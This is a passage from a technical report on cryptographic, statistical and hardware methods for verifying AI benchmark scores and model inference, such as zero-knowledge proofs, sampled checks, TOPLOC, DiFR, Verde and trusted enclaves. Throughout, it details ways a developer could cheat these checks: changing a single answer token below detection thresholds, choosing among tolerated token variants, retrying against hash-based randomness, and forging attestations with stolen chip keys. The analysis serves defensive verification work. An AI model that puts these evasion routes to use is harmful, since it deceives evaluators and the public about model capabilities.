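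An honest provider that tries to prove replies it has already sent to customers would therefore fail the strict check nearly every time. FlashProve has an optional setting that accepts tokens other than the most likely one, but a check loose enough to pass an honest provider's floating-point replies may also pass some replies from a slightly altered model.

A developer can avoid the problem by running the benchmark on the integer version, which still shows that it has a model with the claimed ability. The proved score will probably slightly underestimate the original model's. In all six of Solberg's comparisons, which covered three models and two tests, the integer version scored 0.6 to 1.7 points below the original. FlashProve's report includes no such comparison, as Solberg points out, so a developer using FlashProve would need to publish both scores for its own model.

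The two versions can still behave differently in ways that don't show up in a score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, while the original did so in 92, yet the integer version's score was only 1.7 points lower. A shift like this could matter much more for a claim about how a model behaves, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests, than for a claim about its exam score.

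A provider could also remove the mismatch by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg wrote an inference engine for this. With one request at a time, it generates text slightly faster than standard software running an 8-bit floating-point version of the same model. With 32 requests, it reaches 79% of that software's generation speed. Processing the prompts takes 2.7 times as long. Accuracy would drop by about a point, and the provider would have to replace its inference software, which is a lot to ask of a company that has already tuned it heavily.

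### Proving the floating-point model directly

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, takes the opposite approach and leaves the provider's software unchanged. The inference engine runs in its usual floating-point arithmetic while the system records the numbers that pass between operations. After the reply is finished, the prover commits to the record and proves only a random selection of operations. For each one, it shows that the recorded output is within a permitted rounding error of the correct result for the recorded inputs. Because each check starts from the engine's own inputs, rounding errors cannot build up from one operation to the next. Song tested about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products from five models and found no case where an honest computation failed the check.

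If a share σ of the work is wrong, then k random draws all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half of the work is wrong, the chance that 105 draws all miss the wrong half is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which leaves a wide safety margin even if a cheating provider keeps retrying in private. The system makes 105 draws from each of three pools, or 315 in all. If outsiders supply the random seed after the provider has committed to its record, 153 draws are enough to keep the error probability below about one in a million.

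These guarantees apply only when about half the work or more is wrong. By default, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and pass every time. Song chose this threshold because the usual ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation. But a benchmark answer often depends on a single token. A developer could let the model write 500 tokens of reasoning, change the final letter from B to C, and stay far below the threshold. One of the draws might hit that token, but Song explicitly excludes small output changes from the guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 draws and about 6.6 times the proving time, and the developer could still change the letter.

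The system is also far from handling models of frontier size. The only full-strength proofs of a complete reply are for Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a six-hundredth as many weights as Maverick. One of these proofs took 570 seconds, including 450 on the graphics processor, while the inference took 5.5. Song's run on a model with 4 billion weights used only a few draws, and the test on a 30-billion-weight model covered one component and revealed the weights it used. Because proving a reply takes about a hundred times as long as inference, Song suggests proving no more than 1% of replies, chosen at random. That may deter a commercial provider, but it would leave most of a benchmark unproved.

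FlashProve-Next addresses a problem that a benchmark developer can avoid, and it gives up the exactness that a benchmark needs. For now, the integer systems are the better choice for proving a capability claim.

### What longer texts do to the cost

Sable accepts texts up to 16 times longer than FlashProve's, so its timings give the best public indication of how proving time grows with length. On Qwen2.5-32B, proving a single text of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, proving four such texts together takes 253.1 seconds, and proving a single text of 16,384 tokens takes 397.5 seconds. The single long text takes longer than the four shorter ones, despite having the same total number of tokens, because the work of attention grows with the square of a text's length.

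Three measurements are enough to fix the three constants of a simple model. With N for the total number of tokens and L for the length of each text,

seconds ≈ 39 + 0.0101 × N + 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ × (sum of L² over the texts).

For a text of 16,384 tokens, the last term is about 193 seconds, nearly half of the total. For a text of 131,072 tokens, it would be about 12,300 seconds out of 13,700, and the proof would take 3.8 hours. A million tokens would take about eight and a half days. These are extrapolations far beyond the measured range, and Sable cannot currently produce proofs for texts this long, because a text of 32,000 tokens already exceeded its card's 96 GB of memory.

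Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384, at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. These costs are too low to limit Sable's use. The larger drawback for a closed developer is that each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model.

### Two bills

Suppose a developer wants to prove 500 answers with FlashProve, and that each question and its answer together fill the 1,024 tokens. At Anthropic's rates for Maverick:

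- Proving: 512,000 tokens ÷ 110 per second ≈ 4,650 seconds, or 1.3 GPU-hours.
- Proof files: 500 × 18.78 MB ≈ 9.4 GB.
- Checking: 500 × 17 seconds ≈ 2.4 hours on a machine with 24 threads.

The commitment takes the developer another 39 minutes, once per model. The verifier can check all 500 proofs in under eight minutes, rather than 2.4 hours, if each of the 24 threads checks a different proof and the machine has enough memory. Using all the threads on one proof hardly helps. According to Help Net Security, a single thread checks a proof in 21 seconds, and 24 threads together take 17 seconds.

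By default, FlashProve proves one token per proof, which is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a letter. For written answers, the developer can use the looser optional setting at no measurable extra cost. Proving strictly that each token was the most likely one would require a separate proof for each token. For 500 answers of 300 tokens, the developer would need 150,000 proofs, or about 390 GPU-hours and 2.8 terabytes if every proof takes as long as a full-length one. Sable proves every token of a reply exactly in one go. For 500 texts of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, it would take about 13 GPU-hours, cost $32 and produce 71 GB of proofs, but only a developer that doesn't need to keep its weights secret could use it.

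The second bill is for proving that one particular model wrote the roughly six billion tokens that Anthropic reports for its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At the same rates:

- Proving: 6 billion tokens ÷ 110 per second ≈ 55 million seconds, or about 15,000 GPU-hours.
- Proof files: 5.9 million × 18.78 MB ≈ 110 terabytes.
- Checking: 5.9 million × 17 seconds ≈ 3.2 years on one machine, or about two months with one proof per thread.

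A thousand H100s would make the proofs in 15 hours, and a hundred ordinary servers would check them in less than a day. A company that can pay for dozens of agents to write six billion tokens could probably pay for the proofs too.

The bill is too low, however. It assumes that Claude takes as much work per token as Maverick, but Anthropic hasn't published Claude's size. By Solberg's measure, a model that used 100 billion weights per token would take about six times as long. The bill also covers only the tokens that the agents wrote, while a proof also has to process the files, error messages and earlier work that agents spend much of their time reading. FlashProve could not produce these proofs at all, because an agent picks each token based on everything in its context, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Cutting the record into pieces of 1,024 tokens would prove only what the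 model would have written after seeing each piece alone.

### Claims within reach

A developer can now prove the score of a mixture-of-experts model of Maverick's size on a test with short questions and short answers while keeping the weights secret. Most of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is short enough. In Solberg's sample, an MMLU question preceded by five worked examples averages about 700 tokens and the answer is a single letter, so FlashProve's strict default completely covers a question of that length. Proving all 14,042 questions would take about 36 GPU-hours and produce 264 GB of proofs. A GSM8K question with eight worked examples averages about 1,330 tokens before the model writes anything, so the developer would have to leave out some examples.

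These tests do not separate frontier models from the rest, since open models with about 30 billion weights already score around 80% on MMLU. The claims people argued about in 2026 concerned long reasoning and agents. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness began to drop old messages only once a game's history had passed 175,000 characters, or over 40,000 tokens at a typical four characters per token. That is about 40 times FlashProve's limit and more than twice Sable's.

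The length of the text is therefore a bigger obstacle than the size of the model. FlashProve hides the weights of a very large model but handles only 1,024 tokens, while Sable handles 16,384 but reveals the weights. Attestable claims to combine hidden weights with 16,000 tokens. If it published its code and a soundness analysis, proofs could cover reasoning problems of moderate length almost immediately. Adding the zero-knowledge layers that Solberg plans for Sable would have the same result. Those layers would also shrink the proofs, because the developer would publish a short proof that the long one passes the check. Solberg estimates that the first layer would add about 10% to the proving time, but has built only part of it.

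Attention also has to require less computation. In some current models, most layers attend to only a limited stretch of preceding text, and Solberg expects this to remove most of the comparisons that a proof has to cover. For such a model, the computation needed for a proof would grow much more slowly with the length of the text than in the formula for Qwen2.5-32B. A developer that expects to prove its claims has a reason to choose such an architecture before training, since it can't easily change the architecture afterwards.

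## Cheaper checks by sampling, re-running and activation records

A verifier that accepts a small risk of error can thoroughly check a random sample of answers instead of requiring a proof of every one. From the results, it can work out how many of the unchecked answers the developer could have forged.

The formula for FlashProve-Next's random draws also works for whole answers. If the developer forged a share f of the answers and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one forgery is

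1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If the developer forged 5% of the answers, 60 checks catch it with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If 1% were forged, the same probability takes about 300 checks. In general, 95% certainty takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction forged, regardless of the total number of answers. Sampling therefore saves the most time on big tests. With FlashProve, proving 300 MMLU questions would take about 46 minutes, against 36 hours for the whole exam.

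If 60 checks find nothing, the developer has probably forged less than 5% of the answers, and the score is at most about five points too high. That is close to the 4.3-point margin of error from drawing only 500 questions, so a verifier gains little by checking many more answers. But a small forgery can easily go undetected. If a developer changes five answers out of 500 to gain one point, a verifier who checks 60 answers has a 53% chance of missing all five.

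Repeated tests make forgery more likely to be caught. A developer that forges 1% of its answers has a 45% chance of being caught in one test with 60 checks, and a 99.8% chance of being caught at least once in ten such tests. Sampling therefore works better for a company that faces regular audits and has a reputation to lose than for one that makes a single spectacular claim.

### Why the developer must commit before the draw

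The formula works only if the developer can't tell which answers the verifier will check. A developer that knew the 60 sampled questions in advance would run the model on only those and make up the other answers. It must commit to every answer first, for example by publishing the Merkle root of the complete list. The two sides can then draw the sample jointly, as they drew the questions. The developer opens the chosen answers and proves that the model produced them, and the rules should count a refusal as a forgery.

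Before the sample is drawn, the developer must commit to everything the verifier may inspect, including any intermediate numbers from the computation. Otherwise, the developer could invent suitable numbers after the draw.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a working system that relies on the same uncertainty. The project trained a language model on text generated by many independent, untrusted computers. Validators checked randomly chosen batches, paid contributors for valid ones and penalised them for invalid ones. Contributors couldn't know which batches the validators would check, so they had a reason to do all of them properly.

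### Opening random paths through the computation

Sampling can also reduce the computation needed to check a single answer. Anchuri and colleagues have the prover commit to the whole trace of a computation (the activation, or output, of every neuron in the network) and then open only a few of these values.

A neuron multiplies the activations of its parents in the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function φ:

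aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ).

Suppose a neuron's three parents have activations 2, 1 and 4, with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25. The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the trace must contain an activation of 1 for this neuron. The protocol checks a chain of such neurons.

1. The developer publishes a weight commitment.
2. For each question, the prover runs the model and sends the answer with a Merkle root of the trace.
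3. The verifier sends a random number, which selects one neuron in the output layer, one of its parents, one of that neuron's parents, and so on back to the input.
4. For every neuron on this path, the prover opens its activation, its parents' activations and the weights between them.
5. The verifier checks the openings against the two commitments and repeats each neuron's arithmetic.

A simpler test would pick neurons at random from the network. Anchuri and colleagues rejected it because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. Checking a path also has the advantage that the path ends at the question, which the prover cannot alter.

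With Llama-2-7B on the same machine, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. Checking took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. Provers have become roughly fifty times faster since zkLLM, so the speed advantage over the best of them is probably closer to a thousandfold.

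In exchange, the verifier has to rely on a statistical assumption called trace separation, which is that if two models give clearly different outputs, their activations also differ in many places. Nobody has proved this for real networks, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it. They trained two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels, and ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs. The activations differed measurably on all 176,100 random paths, even when both models correctly answered "dog". They also compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version on 25 short texts. The two versions' weights differ by only about 5%, but their activations diverged in every block of layers, by an average of 0.013 in the first and 0.267 in the last.

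The formal guarantee covers only a prover that honestly runs a different model. A dishonest prover could run the other model and then construct a false trace that fits the committed weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B with the optimisation method used in training, and across about 3.5 million paths the closest forgery still missed by 0.373. They also tried swapping the model's most likely and least likely tokens and adjusting the activations to match, which left detectable deviations too. But that swap is unusually crude, and somebody who wants a better benchmark score would more likely swap the model's first choice for its second.

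The paper also acknowledges that if the prover falsifies one neuron in a layer of N, a single random path passes through that neuron with probability only 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the spot-check formula gives about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detection. At 3.4 MB each, these paths would take up 42 GB, about three times the size of the model, unless many of the openings overlapped. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating by language models as an open problem.

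The low detection rate also makes it unsafe to replace the verifier's random number with a hash, since a cheating prover could retry in private until it got a path that didn't expose the cheating. Each check therefore needs a live verifier or another outside source of randomness.

The method gives good evidence that a provider hasn't switched to a cheaper model, but much weaker evidence that nobody changed one letter in a multiple-choice answer.

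### TOPLOC's activation records

If the verifier has its own copy of the model, it can run the model again. This takes less time than the original run, because one pass over the finished text is enough. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is three to five times faster in practice. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) claims that verification takes about 1% of the computation needed for inference, but its formula counts only the prompt tokens, and the verifier has to process the reply as well.

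The provider can make the comparison more sensitive by sending a record of its activations with the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a very compact record. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the last layer's activations, which are 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, and keeps the 128 largest with their positions. Small activations are more sensitive to rounding. In 2,000 replies, the exponent (the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size) matched between the original run and the re-run for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

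Storing 128 pairs of positions and values directly would take 768 bytes, at six bytes per pair. TOPLOC instead stores a polynomial that passes through all the pairs. Just as two points determine a line, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients, and each coefficient takes two bytes. The modulus, which keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers, takes two more bytes, so the record is 258 bytes. Storing the last layer's activations for all 32 tokens would take 262,000 bytes. For 500 benchmark answers of 300 tokens each, the records would total about 1.2 MB.

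The verifier computes the same activations from its own copy of the model and compares them with the polynomial's values. It rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the verifier used these limits to accept every honest run across several types of graphics processor and detect every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to detect smaller changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision.

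They also raise the more serious objection that an activation record shows only that the model could have processed a text, not that it wrote it. A developer could write the correct answers to a benchmark by hand, run the real model over them and record valid activations. Anyone verifying test scores must therefore also check that the decoding rule would have picked those tokens.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier check selected activations against a commitment instead of re-running the model, and the verifier doesn't need a GPU. On Llama 2, this added 0.97% to inference time for the prover and 0.12% for the verifier. But the guarantee is again statistical, and the setup makes the model public.

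### Why two honest runs can differ

An evaluator that re-runs a model can't simply check that the new text matches the original, because a model can reply differently to the same prompt even when it always chooses the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 such runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies.

The cause is the rounding described earlier, which can make a customer's reply depend on how busy the server is. Different graphics processors, software versions and ways of splitting a model across processors also change the order of additions. In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens at a time, so other people's requests can affect which experts process a token.

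He's team showed that most of this variation disappears if the software adds numbers in the same order whatever the number of requests. Two runs then agree exactly if they use the same model, software and type of processor. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends this to different types of processor with a software library called RepOps. To multiply two matrices, RepOps computes the entries of the result in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in sequence. Running Llama 3.1 8B this way took about twice as long as with standard software. The library also works only on a single graphics processor and in 32-bit precision, while large models usually run on many processors at lower precision.

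A developer that has already made an integer version of its model for zero-knowledge proofs doesn't need any of this, and a verifier that re-runs that version can require an exact match.

If the developer wants to test its floating-point model, the verifier has to tolerate some difference between runs. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) ran small Llama and Qwen models on three-token sequences and added up the differences between the scores that two runs gave to each token in the vocabulary. Runs of the unmodified model with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9. After a single step of extra training, the difference was at least 471, and after rounding the weights to eight bits it was at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues recommend a limit of 15 to 20. The gap is wide, but they didn't compare different types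 of processor, and rounding errors can build up in longer texts.

### Checking the tokens with DiFR

Comparing scores requires the provider to send them, but Token-DiFR, a method devised by Karvonen and colleagues, needs only the text and the random seed. It works with software that picks each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total, as most serving software does. If the provider and verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so only rounding can make them pick different tokens.

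Suppose the verifier's totals for three tokens are 5.2, 5.1 and 3.0. If the provider chose the first token, the deviation is 0. If it chose the second, the deviation is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it chose the third, the deviation is 2.2, which is much more suspicious. The verifier averages these deviations over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on machines it trusts.

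In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The method distinguished a model with weights rounded to four bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A subtler shortcut, storing the model's working memory of the text at eight bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A verifier without the seed can test only whether the tokens were likely enough on average, and Karvonen and colleagues got the altered model past that test by adjusting its temperature.

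DiFR detects less when the verifier accepts more variation as honest. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, a verifier that allowed for different types of processor could not detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One popular software package deviated from another about as much as the eight-bit memory did, so Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from the honest group. When provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, DiFR detected even the small changes.

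They argue that a shared seed leaves a provider almost no freedom. That's convincing for a provider that wants to save money by running a worse model, but less so for a benchmark. If honest runs disagree on 2% of tokens, a 500-token reply contains about ten places where the verifier would have to accept either of two tokens. Ten such places allow 1,024 possible replies. A developer could try many of them and submit one that reaches the right answer, and the number of mismatches would still look normal. This is the same problem as choosing among seeds, on a smaller scale. Requiring an exact match on the integer version removes that choice.

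A benchmark verifier should look at the largest deviation in each answer as well as the average. Changing one letter at the end of a long reply hardly affects the average, but it produces a large deviation if the model strongly preferred another letter. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that giving more weight to rare, large deviations made the method better at detecting occasional sampling errors.

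They also tested their own activation records, which compress each set of activations by random projection and need only two tokens to detect the use of four-bit weights. Like TOPLOC's records, these don't show how the provider chose its tokens.

### Disputes over a single operation

A verifier that cannot run a model can still settle a disagreement between two parties that can. In a scheme by Arun and colleagues, a client gives the same job to two providers and accepts the results if they match. If they differ, a referee looks for the operation where the two computations diverged.

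A model run is a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix products. Both providers hash the inputs and outputs of each operation and send the hashes to the referee, who finds the first hash that differs. If the providers agree on an operation's inputs but not on its output, the referee asks for the inputs, repeats the operation and sees who was wrong. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks which version matches the earlier output or the committed weights. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Their protocol also covers training, where the referee first has to find the disputed training step.

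Verde includes RepOps because the referee's decision is reliable only if the providers' arithmetic is repeatable. Without RepOps, two honest providers could get different results because of rounding, and the referee would have to rule against one of them.

The client is guaranteed the right result if at least one provider is honest. If both give the same false answer, there is no dispute and the error goes unnoticed, and if their false answers differ, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. For a benchmark, the second provider should therefore be someone with an interest in finding mistakes, such as a competitor, but a developer would be especially reluctant to give a competitor its weights.

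### Who has to hold the weights

| Check | Who needs the full weights besides the developer | What else the check reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled answers | nobody | nothing about the weights, if the proof system hides them |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | nobody | some weights and activations with each path |
| TensorCommitments | the setup publishes the model | — |
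| TOPLOC and DiFR | whoever re-runs the model | — |
| Refereed disputes (Verde) | the second provider | the referee sees the inputs of the disputed operation, which can include weights |

If a model is open, anyone can get the copy needed to check it. LMArena, for example, downloaded Llama 4 Maverick, ran it and compared the results. A customer can also use DiFR to check a company that rents out an open model, by asking for the most likely token each time so that no seed is needed.

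A check that requires handing over the weights is no use between rivals. The random-path check by Anchuri and colleagues comes closest to avoiding this, but about half of each 3.4 MB proof is weights and the hashes that authenticate them. The researchers suggest proving the arithmetic along the path in zero knowledge instead of revealing it. That should be much faster than proving the whole model, but they haven't built it, and the 1/N limit would remain.

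A closed developer can already commit to all its answers and give full zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of them. This keeps the weights secret and cuts the proving time for a large test by 90% or more, but each sampled answer must still fit within the prover's limit, which is 1,024 tokens for FlashProve. Re-running is the practical option for longer answers, but it requires a second machine that the developer trusts not to leak the weights and that the verifier trusts to report the result correctly.

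## Running the test inside trusted hardware

Makers of trusted hardware offer a machine that both sides could trust. The developer sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator its encrypted questions, to a sealed area of the machine called an enclave. The model answers the questions there, and only the agreed result comes out. This hides the weights from the evaluator and, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, also hides the questions from the developer.

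### A private evaluation step by step

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions and a developer has already published a commitment to its model's weights. The steps below follow the procedure of Trask and colleagues, with an added check of the commitment.

1. The two sides agree on a program that loads a model, asks it the questions, grades the answers and outputs a score.
2. One side rents a machine with trusted hardware and starts the program in an enclave. This side can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
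3. Each side sends the enclave a fresh random number and gets back an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running.
4. Each side compares the attestation with the agreed program and withdraws if they differ.
5. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
6. Once both sides approve, the program hashes the weights, compares the result with the weight commitment, runs the test and releases a signed score.
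7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its encryption keys.

The final signature should cover the hashes of the program, weights and test as well as the score, so that nobody can later attach the score to a different model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a more detailed version, in which the enclave hashes the weights once at startup and then, for each answer, signs a statement that ties this hash to the input, the fixed instructions and the output.

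Both sides need to read the program because an enclave protects whatever it runs, including code that copies the questions to the developer. But the developer's software may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include matrix multiplication, but nothing that sends data over a network.

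### From the chip factory to the attestation

An attestation depends on a chain of digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

The chain starts in the factory, where the chip maker burns unique secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives its private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. The processor signs a report containing these hashes.

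The evaluator checks the chain starting with the chip maker's certificate, which shows that the signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator's random number in the report shows that the report is new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. The evaluator encrypts the questions with this key, so another machine that forwarded a genuine report couldn't read them.

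The hashes in the report are useful only if the evaluator knows which source code they belong to. Anyone who compiles the published code should therefore get exactly the same file, so that even one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. Nobody outside the chip maker can make this check for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their code is secret.

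A server can run these checks automatically and release a decryption key only to a machine that passes. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published an open standard for this, which lets a developer send encrypted weights to a customer's machine and withdraw access later. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the standard's public test suite checks the protocol's logic on synthetic data, so a developer still has to test the actual hardware.

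### Encrypted memory and graphics processors

The processor creates a temporary key at startup and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory, so the operator's software can read that data only in encrypted form.

A large language model also needs graphics processors, and Nvidia's H100 was the first to support this kind of protection. The main processor and the H100 encrypt the data they exchange. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the graphics processor also produces its own attestation, which lets a verifier confirm that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running in confidential mode. Nvidia's newer B200 also encrypts the links between graphics processors, so a model can be spread over several processors.

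This last feature removes a restriction that was serious until recently. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the lack of support for several graphics processors working together as the central limitation of trusted hardware. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reported tests on eight B200s running together.

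### Trials so far

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, which develops the evaluation software PySyft, tested an H100 enclave with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology question set. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The secrecy was incomplete, because the evaluator could see the model's architecture and, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds, Anthropic could read the evaluation code.

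*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also lets customers check that the audited model wrote the replies they receive. The enclave publishes its signed score in a public log. When a customer later sends a question, another enclave loads the model, checks its hash against the log and signs the reply. An enclave can also convert a model to lower precision and sign a statement linking the two versions. A developer could use the same step to link the integer version in a zero-knowledge proof to the floating-point original.

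Their prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processor. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, reduced to four bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and 202 on a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Using the enclave multiplied the cost by 2.2, because it needed a larger rented machine, and the lack of a graphics processor multiplied it by nearly 22. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while a higher-precision copy on the graphics processor scored 58.9%.

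The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google model in this way. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses in their trial themselves, so an outsider would have to trust their marking.

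Trask and colleagues do not report the scores or the running time, and their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. They acknowledge several weaknesses in the pilot. Gemini's software contained proprietary components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of it or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system file exactly, although its source code is public. The evaluators also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation, even though Google was the developer and owned the machine.

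Anthropic is working on similar protection for the weights and customers' data in its everyday service. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), based on research with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes a small loader program that sits in front of the AI chips. Only the loader can decrypt the weights, and it accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed. The design suits chips that don't fully support confidential computing, but it relies on the data centre operator for physical security. Anthropic calls the work an early sketch. It is also considering letting outside parties run their own key servers, which would let an evaluator withhold the test questions until the right software was running.

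### Speed and model size

The slowdown depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, compared confidential and ordinary runs on the same machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used the type of Google Cloud machine that hosted the Gemini pilot.

| Measured by | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Loss of speed |
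|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | eight B200s | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3.5, 397 billion, 4,000-token prompts | eight B200s | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3.5, 397 billion, 32,000-token prompts | eight B200s | 2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3, 8 billion, unmodified software | one B200 | 34 to 39% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion | one H100 | 15% |
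| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | one H100 | 17% |

The last two figures are lower than the 17.7% and 21.1% in the original paper, which divides the difference by the slower speed instead of the normal one.

Arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Most of the delay on a single graphics processor comes from communication with the main processor. Sending the graphics processor one instruction takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, so the extra time added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. With several graphics processors, encrypting the traffic between them adds a further delay that software cannot remove.

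The largest model in these tests, Qwen3.5, has 397 billion weights, about as many as Llama 4 Maverick. Eight B200s together have almost 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Larger models need several servers. In confidential mode, Nvidia's chips can't use their usual direct connection between servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a model down. The most capable closed models may have this problem, since Trask and colleagues expect them to need clusters of machines.

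### Compared with zero-knowledge proofs

A well-configured enclave adds a few percent to the running time, whereas FlashProve's proofs multiply it by 72. The enclave also runs the developer's usual floating-point software, including random sampling, so nobody has to make an integer version. Asad and Grunseid tested prompts of 32,000 tokens, far beyond FlashProve's limit. Harnesses and tools can run in the same enclave as the model, and the attestation then covers them without separate proofs.

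Enclaves are also the only practical way so far to keep the questions from the developer, because secure multi-party computation is far slower. An evaluator could reuse the questions for several rounds, as long as the developer receives only the score.

The developer and the verifier have to set up the enclave before the run. The developer can't add an attestation later to a run that took place on an ordinary machine, although it could still produce a zero-knowledge proof of that run. The verifier also has to trust the chip maker and everyone with physical access to the machine.

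### Physical attacks on current chips

In late 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment to extract cryptographic keys from current Intel and AMD processors. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Two slightly earlier attacks worked only on machines with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia's protection depends on the main processor's, and that the researchers showed they could also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.

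Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to fix the problem. Noze points out that Nvidia's documentation for the H100 had already excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the chip protects against. When OPAQUE released its standard in September 2026, it referred users to the research and did not claim to have solved the problem.

An attacker who only read the enclave's memory could steal the weights or the questions. An attacker with the signing key could do more harm to a benchmark by forging an attestation for any program, weights and score without running the test. The signature would be valid, so a verifier couldn't tell that it came from a stolen copy of the key rather than from the chip. The chip maker can revoke a compromised chip's certificate, but only if it finds out about the theft.

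### When the developer owns the machine

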